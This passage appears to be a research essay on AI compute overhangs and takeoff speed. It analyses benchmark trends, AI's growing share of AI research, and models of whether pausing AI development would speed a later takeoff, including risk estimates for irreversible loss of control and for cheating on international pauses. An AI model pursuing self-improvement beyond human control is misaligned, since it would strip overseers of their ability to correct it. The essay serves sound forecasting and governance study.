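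Meta used about 31 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $60 million to rent at $2 each. That is only twelve times Jones's figure for GPT-3, because chips had come to do much more computation per dollar. If companies had waited for these better chips, the money Jones thought they could spend would have bought even more computation than he supposed.

Training compute had been doubling every three and a half months when Jones wrote. At that pace a hundredfold increase takes just under two years, so even the project he feared would have put AI less than two years ahead of its trend. The increase actually took more than three years, so training runs fell behind the earlier trend. The next tenfold increase was also gradual. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, or a little over fourfold growth a year.

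Part of the explanation is that the surplus in 2020 was mostly money that could have been spent on chips. Jones calculated that GPT-3 needed about 500 chips for a year, about 1 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres. A project a hundred times larger would have needed a whole quarter's sales. Jones recognised that several companies attempting projects of that size at once could exhaust the supply, and that Nvidia would struggle to expand production within months.

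The other obstacle was persuasion. Nine months after the essay, Jones wrote that events had fallen well short of his fears. He still believed companies could afford vastly larger projects, but convincing the people who controlled the budgets had been much harder than he expected. GPT-3 had changed his mind so completely that he turned his career towards AI safety, and he had assumed other people would react similarly. One of his readers had suggested at the time that Google's researchers did not share OpenAI's belief that bigger models of the same kind would keep getting better.

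Jones also considered what would follow a thousandfold increase. He expected investment to keep growing if the resulting model was obviously better than people at a wide range of work, and hoped that progress would slow to the pace of Moore's law if it wasn't. Models of that size arrived in 2025. They were not obviously better than people at most jobs, but they were useful enough to sell, and companies kept buying chips.

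The episode shows that a gap between what developers spend and what they could spend can close over years. It is weaker evidence about an overhang that a single insight could let developers exploit, because developers in 2020 only had to believe that spending more would work and didn't need to discover anything first.

### One small jump and a steeper line

A sudden advance might be easier to see in what AI can do than in what companies spend. Epoch AI scales its capabilities index so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. It found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, which it reports as a 90 per cent increase in pace.

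The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before they answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record in June 2024. Less than three months later, OpenAI's o1-mini beat it by 6.6 points, scoring 136.6. In the series that Epoch AI published in September 2026, models without this training improved by about 6 points a year, so the gain was equal to about thirteen months of progress. Subtracting the three months that had passed, as AI Impacts does, leaves a jump of about ten months. Epoch AI's uncertainty about o1-mini's score means the jump could have been between about three months and just over a year.

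That is far below the ten-year minimum AI Impacts uses to count a jump. At the current pace of 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 140 points. By comparison, 66 points separate LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in February 2023, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026.

Reasoning models do fit a pattern Grace noticed in other technologies, in which a jump comes with a lasting change of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves by fitting each to earlier scores and checking how well it predicted later ones. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a "singularity" curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. On three of four measures of AI ability, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted the later scores best. The line for reasoning models started higher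 and rose two to three times as fast.

Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data available in April 2026 could not rule out a pace that was still increasing. The three measures also mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train a model by trial and error. The fourth measure, WeirdML, tests whether models can solve unusual machine-learning problems in five attempts without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

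Reasoning models may be the closest recent AI has come to a computing overhang. A new training method got much better results from models that developers already knew how to build. But developers also began spending more compute on each answer at about the same time, and Epoch AI does not separate the two effects. If this was an overhang, it advanced AI by less than about a year, and the faster progress that followed was still slow enough to measure from one release to the next.

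The line has stayed fairly straight since then. Using scores up to August 2026, Epoch AI estimated a pace of 14 points a year since September 2024. That trend implied a score of about 165 for early September, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from 162 to 171. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out that week, scored 167. GPT-5 had scored 17 points less thirteen months earlier, so the gain was about 16 points a year.

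Two more leading models followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated the 9th, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The trend for that week is about 168, with an interval of 164 to 174. A model scoring 182 would be a full year ahead of the trend, so even a jump much smaller than those AI Impacts looks for would be visible in the index.

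OpenAI's own results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest a modest gain in ability and a large fall in cost. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, the model scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK. The comparison depends on the settings OpenAI chose. If the fall in cost reflects less computation per task, the same chips could do about three times as much of this work as they could in September. Existing chips could then run more copies of the model, even without a leap in ability.

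### Tasks too long to test

METR measures a model's ability by its 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to a fifth.

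The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's January 2026 figures show it doubling every three months since 2024, while several later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. Epoch AI finds a smaller acceleration, of 40 per cent, starting in October 2024. The size of the acceleration depends on which years and which curve the analyst chooses, but all these estimates show one.

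A jump equal to ten years of progress at the old rate would be 17 doublings, enough to take a model from one-hour tasks to 130,000-hour tasks, or about 65 years of full-time work. METR could not observe such a jump because its tasks are too short. It estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos, tested in March 2026, and considers values above 16 hours unreliable. If the next model had managed 160-hour tasks, more than a year ahead of schedule, the tests could not have distinguished it from a model only slightly better than Mythos.

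Longer tasks are harder to score. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's safety report on a biology exercise in which teams worked with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September. But these are guesses about teams of people working with AI, and the report also describes persistent failures of judgement by the model. The estimates cannot replace a series of timed tasks that a model either completes or fails.

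Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of their release. They want to track several imperfect measures at once to detect a discontinuity as it happens. METR's difficulty shows why one measure isn't enough. A measure can rise smoothly for years and then stop being informative shortly before the period people most want to observe.

### From 0.5 per cent to 99.9

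ARC-AGI-3 looks like the best recent example of a discontinuity. The test puts an AI system in a simple game without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest-scoring leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different test harness, which is the software that connects a model to the games.

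The last increase came from changing the harness, with the same model. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the standard harness removes the model's private reasoning after every move so that ARC Prize can compare different companies' models on equal terms. The other harness lets Astra keep that reasoning, as a person would remember what they had just tried. This change raised the score by 37 points, more than the 33-point difference between Claude Opus 5 in July and Astra in September.

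The standard harness is the right one for comparing Astra with earlier models, because ARC Prize tested those models without the feature. But people who use Astra for real work would probably let it keep its notes. Anyone who had seen only the 62.7 per cent would have underestimated what it could do, which makes the gap between the two scores a capability overhang rather than a computing overhang.

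The rise from March to September was a real improvement in the models, though the percentages exaggerate how sudden it was. Scores on a test with a floor and a ceiling tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI uses such a curve to build its mathematics index, where a model with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = e^{a(\theta-b)}$$

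Here *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Equal gains in ability multiply the odds of success by the same factor. If the odds on ARC-AGI-3 tripled every month, starting from a score of 0.5 per cent, the scores in the next five months would be 1.5, 4, 12, 29 and 55 per cent. A model tested in early September, a little over five months after the start, would score about 64 per cent.

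The real scores are very close to this curve, as you would expect if models were improving steadily across the range of difficulty that the test covers. But three scores are weak evidence for any curve, and the formula ignores that ARC-AGI-3 also rewards solving a game in few moves. Tripling the odds every month is also very fast, and nobody can say how many years of earlier progress it equals, because the test has no scores from before March.

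Developers may also have improved their systems with this kind of test in mind. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' warning that Astra's record scores depend on heavily optimised prompts. The president of the ARC Prize Foundation still called Astra a "meaningful step change", because it learned the games efficiently as well as solving them. The foundation also said that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI, because the test's games are closed and predictable in ways the world isn't.

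GPT-6 Astra was less than two points above the trend on Epoch AI's index, so it was a leap on one test but close to an ordinary advance on the average of many. A hard takeoff would need a leap in abilities that matter for research or acquiring power, and learning new games quickly could be one of them. But if Astra's ability to learn had improved a hundredfold in every field, its scores on other tests should have risen much more than they did.

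### How much AI speeds up AI research

Companies now publish some figures on how much of their AI research is done by AI. At Anthropic, the share that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, which is a reason for caution.

Claude's share of the work doesn't show how much faster research goes. If Claude completed its 26 per cent instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also helps people with tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, because Claude takes time and people have to check its work.

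Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration that it can attribute to AI. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for speeding up AI research. thezvi objects that only days earlier METR had published an estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic. That estimate was for a more advanced model that Anthropic uses internally, but thezvi considers the two models fairly close.

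METR's estimates are consistent with both positions. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the speed-up, the central estimate of 1.9 implies that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, and the upper estimate of 3 implies 2.6 times. Anthropic may well be right that it has not reached twofold acceleration, but METR's estimates don't support much confidence in that claim.

By contrast, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, this meant a model that helps each researcher about as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. The next, much higher threshold required AI that fully automates the research. OpenAI might recognise this by a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several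 months in a row.

In *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that the feedback has begun to compound. He accepts that progress sped up after 2024 but argues that the rate has not kept climbing since. The index is consistent with his view so far. If AI were making each year's research much faster than the last, the line should be curving upwards, unless new ideas were becoming harder to find at about the same rate.

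A recent change could still be too small to see, however. If the pace doubled tomorrow, from 14 points a year to 28, the best score would rise above the current trend by a little more than a point each month. The upper end of Epoch AI's interval is about six points above the trend, so the average new record would take around five months to move outside the interval. The index can rule out a large acceleration that began in 2025, but not a doubling that began in the summer of 2026. It also covers few of the models that companies use internally before release, where a runaway would start.

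This record fits Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself. AI has made research faster, perhaps much faster in recent months, while companies have continued to add chips and people. The 2026 pauses in training make the record harder to interpret because they may have lowered the measured trend.

### What each side expected by now

Yudkowsky's best-known forecast was that AI capability would increase quickly and locally, over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes it to argue that AI progress may accelerate for a while without running away. The forecast was for "some point in the development of Artificial Intelligence" and did not cover the years before that point. The straight lines are consistent with his views, because in 1998 he had allowed for steady progress while people kept intervening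 or adding computing power, and people have done both since 2020.

Christiano made the more specific forecast that AI would at first be mediocre at improving itself, and a system that speeds up research less than twofold fits that description. His economic test has no result yet, because world output is growing at only around 3 per cent a year.

The record also goes against the expectation that one project would be far ahead. In Epoch AI's data for mid-August 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were within a point of each other. Google and the Chinese company Moonshot were about five points behind the leader, which is four to five months of progress at the current pace. A lead of a few months matters little while everyone's progress is steady, but it could matter a great deal if the leader's research suddenly became ten times as fast, because the leader could then do four months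 of ordinary work in twelve days.

A hard takeoff as Vinge defined it in 2005 has become difficult to defend. His definition required a transition "without obvious precursors", and AI that writes software, learns unfamiliar games and contributes to its own development is an obvious precursor. A takeoff could still be too quick for people to respond to.

Steady trends do not settle what comes next, mainly because AI has not yet taken over AI research. Forethought describes the view that full automation of this research would be a critical threshold, after which AI could develop its successors without waiting for people. The speed of research could also rise slowly until automation is nearly complete and then very quickly, because the last human tasks hold back the rest.

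There has also been little time for the feedback to build up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that researchers have neglected how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. If a new generation of models takes six months, and coding agents first gave researchers substantial help in early 2025, there have been about three cycles so far. That is too few to tell whether the process will level off or is slowly accelerating, but the length of the cycles is a reason to doubt that the next ones will take only days, unless AI finds a way to improve itself without training a new model.

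Sarma and colleagues think planners should reconsider the case for expecting AGI to take a long time if AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself, or substantially automates more than half of AI research. They want AI companies to track the automation of research internally, because outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable. Anthropic's figure rose from almost nothing to 26 per cent in six months. That is about halfway to the level Sarma and colleagues set for research, though leading a task under supervision is less than automating it.

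## How the overhang argument is used for and against pausing AI development

Some people want AI companies to pause their most advanced work before AI can do most AI research by itself. A common objection is that a pause would make the later takeoff faster and more dangerous. The objection concerns hardware that builds up during the pause, and it has four premises:

1. Hardware keeps improving and accumulating during the pause.
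2. Developers use the extra hardware as soon as the pause ends.
3. AI then passes through each level of ability faster than it would have without a pause.
4. The faster passage does more harm than the extra time did good.

Hardware will build up during a pause only if the pause doesn't restrict chip production and companies keep buying chips. Developers can then use it all at once only if no rule limits how much compute they put into research after the pause. The extra chips will make little difference unless research depends heavily on compute.

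On any date after the pause, a company has about as many chips as it would have had anyway, but less capable AI to help with its research. Its research should therefore go no faster than it would have on that date without the pause. But the company has more chips at each level of AI ability than it would have had without the pause, so it takes less time to reach the next level.

Even then, the pause might be worthwhile. It gives people more time before the takeoff but less during it, so the argument against pausing depends on how much more they could do with the time they lose than with the time they gain.

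### Altman's case for short timelines

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used part of this argument in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. He compared futures in which AGI arrives soon or late and the takeoff is slow or fast, and wrote that many people at OpenAI thought an early arrival with a slow takeoff was safest. One of his reasons, in the passage reproduced in *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, was that an early arrival would make "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang" more likely.

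Altman did not explain there which kind of overhang he meant. Waiting doesn't create unused hardware if developers use new chips as they arrive. A commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* suggested that he might have meant the room to improve an AGI's design. On that reading, an AGI built sooner would use less compute, so improving its design without adding compute would produce a smaller gain.

In the same essay, Altman suggested that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used to create new models. The overhang argument counts against this proposal, because if chip production continued at its usual pace, the limit would itself leave a growing surplus of compute.

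Critics also saw a conflict between Altman's argument and OpenAI's business plans. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* contrasts the argument with his efforts to expand the supply of AI chips, and a later update to the post adds that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. The criticism is fair if Altman was worried that there would be enough chips to run many copies of the first AGI, but weaker if he was worried about a sudden increase in the size of training runs, since OpenAI could train on the new chips as they arrived.

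*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives a fuller version of Altman's argument. It argues that time during a takeoff is more valuable than time before one, so people should be willing to give up some time now to have more later. A moratorium on large training runs would gain time now but lose it later, because it would directly enlarge the overhang. The essay acknowledges that other safety gains could outweigh the benefits of a slow takeoff.

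### The 2023 debate over a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. That September the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on the idea. According to *Debate series*, it opened with posts by David Manheim, Nora Belrose and Thomas Larsen.

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose argued against a pause. Most proposals covered only the development of AI models, and Belrose thought governments would find it much harder to stop work on chips, which have many other uses. The performance per dollar of graphics chips doubled every 2.5 years from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, AI systems would run 16 times as fast after ten years and 256 times as fast after twenty. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately use the better chips to train more powerful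 models.

Belrose believed that almost all the catastrophic risk from AI with the wrong goals came from fast takeoffs, which would leave people little time to notice and correct mistakes. Belrose therefore considered a pause dangerous even if it made the takeoff only somewhat faster. Belrose also expected safety researchers to gain little from the extra time, because they would have to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models. Before GPT-3, they had mostly theories to work with and, in Belrose's view, achieved very little.

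A government could end the pause gradually, but Belrose doubted that it would, because pressure to lift the pause quickly would grow as countries outside it caught up. Belrose also argued that even with a gradual end, the hardware developers could legally use would improve faster than it would have without a pause. That is true if the government lets developers return to the old trend, but it could instead let them continue at the old pace from where they had stopped.

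Expecting a jump could also have the opposite political effect. Governments afraid to end the pause might keep extending it, which would make the overhang larger.

Belrose's figures also imply that chips would improve little during a short pause. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, it rises by 15 per cent in the six months the letter asked for and by 32 per cent in a year. Total computing power grows much faster because companies also buy more chips. If the total doubles every six months, better performance per dollar accounts for about a fifth of the doublings.

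This supports the reply that a pause would reduce the overhang by reducing demand for chips. Companies would have less reason to build huge clusters if they couldn't train larger models on them. But they would still need chips to serve their customers, and they could move those chips to research when the pause ended. They might also keep buying chips if they expected the pause to be short. Demand is more likely to fall during a long or open-ended pause, which is also the kind that would otherwise create the largest overhang.

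If a pause banned only the largest training runs, developers could keep improving their algorithms in smaller ones, which would also add to the catch-up afterward. Suppose that compute quadruples in a year and better algorithms make each unit three times as effective. The first large run after a one-year pause could then have twelve times the effective compute of the last one before it. That jump is big, but it would only bring developers to where they would have been without the pause.

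Supporters of a pause can therefore reply that catch-up at most restores the old trend. In the closest historical match AI Impacts found, the land speed record, progress stalled again slightly below that trend. The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks a pause would make AI more powerful on a given date than it would have been without one. It doesn't answer Belrose's worry about speed, because a sudden return to the trend could still leave people too little time to correct mistakes.

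### What a pause does to the length of a takeoff

Suppose a takeoff would last 18 months without a pause, compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. Compute would quadruple during a one-year pause at the start, so research would restart at twice its original speed.

Since compute quadruples each year, research speed doubles each year. If research restarts *s* times as fast as it was going when the pause began, the number of months from the restart to the end of the takeoff is

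$$T = 12\,\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{2^{1.5}-1}{s}\right)$$

The developers have as much research to do as before, but a faster start lets them finish it in fewer months. This also holds if AI helps with the research, as long as AI of a given ability speeds it up by the same factor with or without a pause.

| Length of pause | Compute at restart | Research speed at restart | Takeoff after restart | Total delay |
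|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 1× | 18 months | none |
| 6 months | 2× | 1.4× | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 1 year | 4× | 2× | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 2 years | 16× | 4× | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 5 years | 1,024× | 32× | about 1 month | 43 months |

A one-year pause delays the end of the takeoff by only about five months, because developers make up the other seven. They never get ahead of where they would have been without the pause. A longer pause gives people much more time overall but makes the takeoff shorter, so five years of preparation would come before a takeoff of about a month.

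The example gives little support to the fear that a short pause would cause a hard takeoff. If computing power doubled every six months, the pause would have to last nearly eight years for the takeoff to fit within the 100 hours in Vinge's definition. If computing power grew only as fast as Belrose's figure for performance per dollar, the pause would have to last about 39 years. A shorter pause could still cause a very fast takeoff if the extra hardware made some new method possible, but the square-root rule doesn't cover that case.

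A pause would delay the takeoff more if investment slowed during it. If computing power grew by only 32 per cent during a one-year pause and then resumed its usual growth, the takeoff would last 16.5 months after the restart and end 10.5 months later than it would have without the pause.

### How catch-up affects risk

Gan combines the same growth rates with a model of the danger during the year and a half that the AI Futures Project forecasts between the Automated Coder and AI that dominates top experts. Gan also adopts the group's judgement that companies going at full speed would have a 75 per cent chance of causing an irreversible loss of control over AI in that period. Other forecasts of this risk are much lower.

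Gan divides the danger into two equal parts. The first grows with each month that people operate AI of a given ability, because the AI has more chances to do harm. The second grows with each gain in ability, however long the gain takes. Three-quarters of the total danger falls in the second half of the model's capability scale, which AI crosses in the last three months.

Under these assumptions, after a one-year pause at the start, AI crosses the first half of the scale about six months faster, but the second half less than a month faster. If the pause instead comes at the halfway point, AI crosses the second half in about a month and a half instead of nearly three. People then get a full extra year just before the most dangerous period, but that period is about half as long.

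In Gan's first scenario, safety research achieves nothing, but a one-year pause at the start still lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The company spends an extra year with relatively weak AI, which adds little danger, and then spends less time operating the more dangerous systems. Catch-up makes the pause safer. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the company spends the year with AI that is already much more dangerous.

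This result assumes that a gain in ability is no more dangerous when it happens quickly, and Gan acknowledges that the overhang worry is about this assumption. If the danger of each gain instead rises in proportion to its speed, the pause makes catastrophe more likely. After the one-year pause, AI passes through every level of ability at least 1.35 times as fast as it would have without one. The extra speed adds at least 0.25 to the cumulative hazard, the model's running total of danger, while the pause removes only 0.17. The model can therefore support either side, depending on an assumption that nobody has tested.

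Useful safety research matters far more than catch-up in Gan's scenario. A month of this research at the usual level removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. If a company pauses for a year at the start, moves its research compute into safety, and then resumes AI development at its original pace, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 per cent. If the company starts the pause six weeks later and afterwards returns to spending half its compute on research, the probability falls to 20 per cent.

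These figures are weaker evidence about the value of a real pause than they seem. Gan got the 8.3 per cent by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, so the large benefit was largely assumed. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

Gan also tests a version of Belrose's argument that researchers need to study advanced models. If stronger AI made safety research three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers had learned at the start no longer applied, the best one-year pause would begin in the tenth month. It would lower the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for a pause at the start. If productivity stayed constant and no knowledge was lost, it would be best to pause immediately.

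### Whether developers have to catch up

Developers with more hardware don't have to do research faster. After a year in which compute quadruples, a company in Gan's scenario can follow its original path of development with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or for its customers. Among plans of this kind that meet Gan's limits on risk and delay, the one with the smallest loss to customers includes a 7.5-month pause and reduces the value of five years of services by about 4 per cent.

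A rule that limited research compute after the pause would therefore prevent much of the catch-up, but companies would have strong reasons to resist it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies competing to finish first. Each gains from going faster but bears only part of the danger it creates. In the model, they finish in 18 months, while a common rule chosen for their joint benefit would lengthen this to 69 months.

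If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly. Growing compute also weakens milder limits. Halving the share of compute that goes to research delays the end of the period only from 18 months to 22.1.

An overhang could make cheating harder to stop while a pause agreed between countries is still in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that stop improving AI but keep adding chips. One starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to copy from the leader as the gap closed. If it waited two years, it would need fewer than six. The visible gap would be the same, but the leading country would have only half as long to discover the cheating and respond.

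Both countries would have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating as this time shrank. In Gan's main example, the cost exceeds the benefit of cooperating after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't work even at the start. If hardware growth doubles compute every three months instead of six, the agreement can last only until month 10.9.

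The exact dates mean little, because Gan had no evidence for the values that the two governments place on each outcome. The finding that the time to respond shrinks is more reliable, but it depends on compute continuing to grow. Gan treats that growth as fixed, although an agreement could limit chip production or investors could spend less. Either change would slow both the catch-up after a pause and any secret attempt to break it.

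### Pacing proposals and pauses in 2026

By 2026, people who wanted to slow AI development were worrying about overhangs themselves. In August the AI Futures Project published four options for pacing American AI companies, which Gan describes:

- a temporary pause during which all compute serves customers;
- minimum shares of compute for customers and published safety research, for example 70 and 25 per cent;
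- a rule that companies may use only older models, for example nine months old, in their own AI research;
- a limit on the risk each company may create, for example a 1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe per month.

The group warned that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff when the agreement ended. In a 2026 paper on when to develop superintelligence, Bostrom also listed a compute overhang among the ways a pause could backfire.

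Using the chips to serve customers doesn't remove the overhang. In the minimum-share example, a company could use only 5 per cent of its compute to make AI more capable. If it had used half before the rule, it could return to half on the day the rule ended, increasing its research compute tenfold even if it had bought no new chips. By the square-root rule, its research would go about three times as fast. Regulators could avoid this sudden jump by raising the permitted share in small steps.

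The AI Futures Project has also proposed a much longer international pause. Its Plan A would have the United States and China stop advancing AI in 2035, at about the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. If compute kept doubling every six months during the pause, the two countries would resume with about a thousand times as much. The plan's effect on the later takeoff therefore depends heavily on whether they also limit the number of chips.

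Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Gan, he thought slowing down could give researchers another year or two for safety work, and that current models make such work far more productive than it was a few years ago. This partly answers Belrose's objection that a pause would leave researchers with nothing better than GPT-4 to study. More productive safety work also makes the time before a takeoff more valuable, which is the main consideration against the overhang argument.

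At the end of September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. It therefore gives them no reason to leave compute unused, but it also doesn't give safety researchers more time.

The pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were too short to show much about catch-up. If compute doubles every six months, it grows by about 5 per cent in two weeks and 12 per cent in a month. By the square-root rule, this would make research about 3 and 6 per cent faster, respectively. Even a month of progress is too small to stand out on Epoch AI's index. A pause would probably have to last many months before anyone could tell a burst of catch-up from the ordinary difference between successive models.
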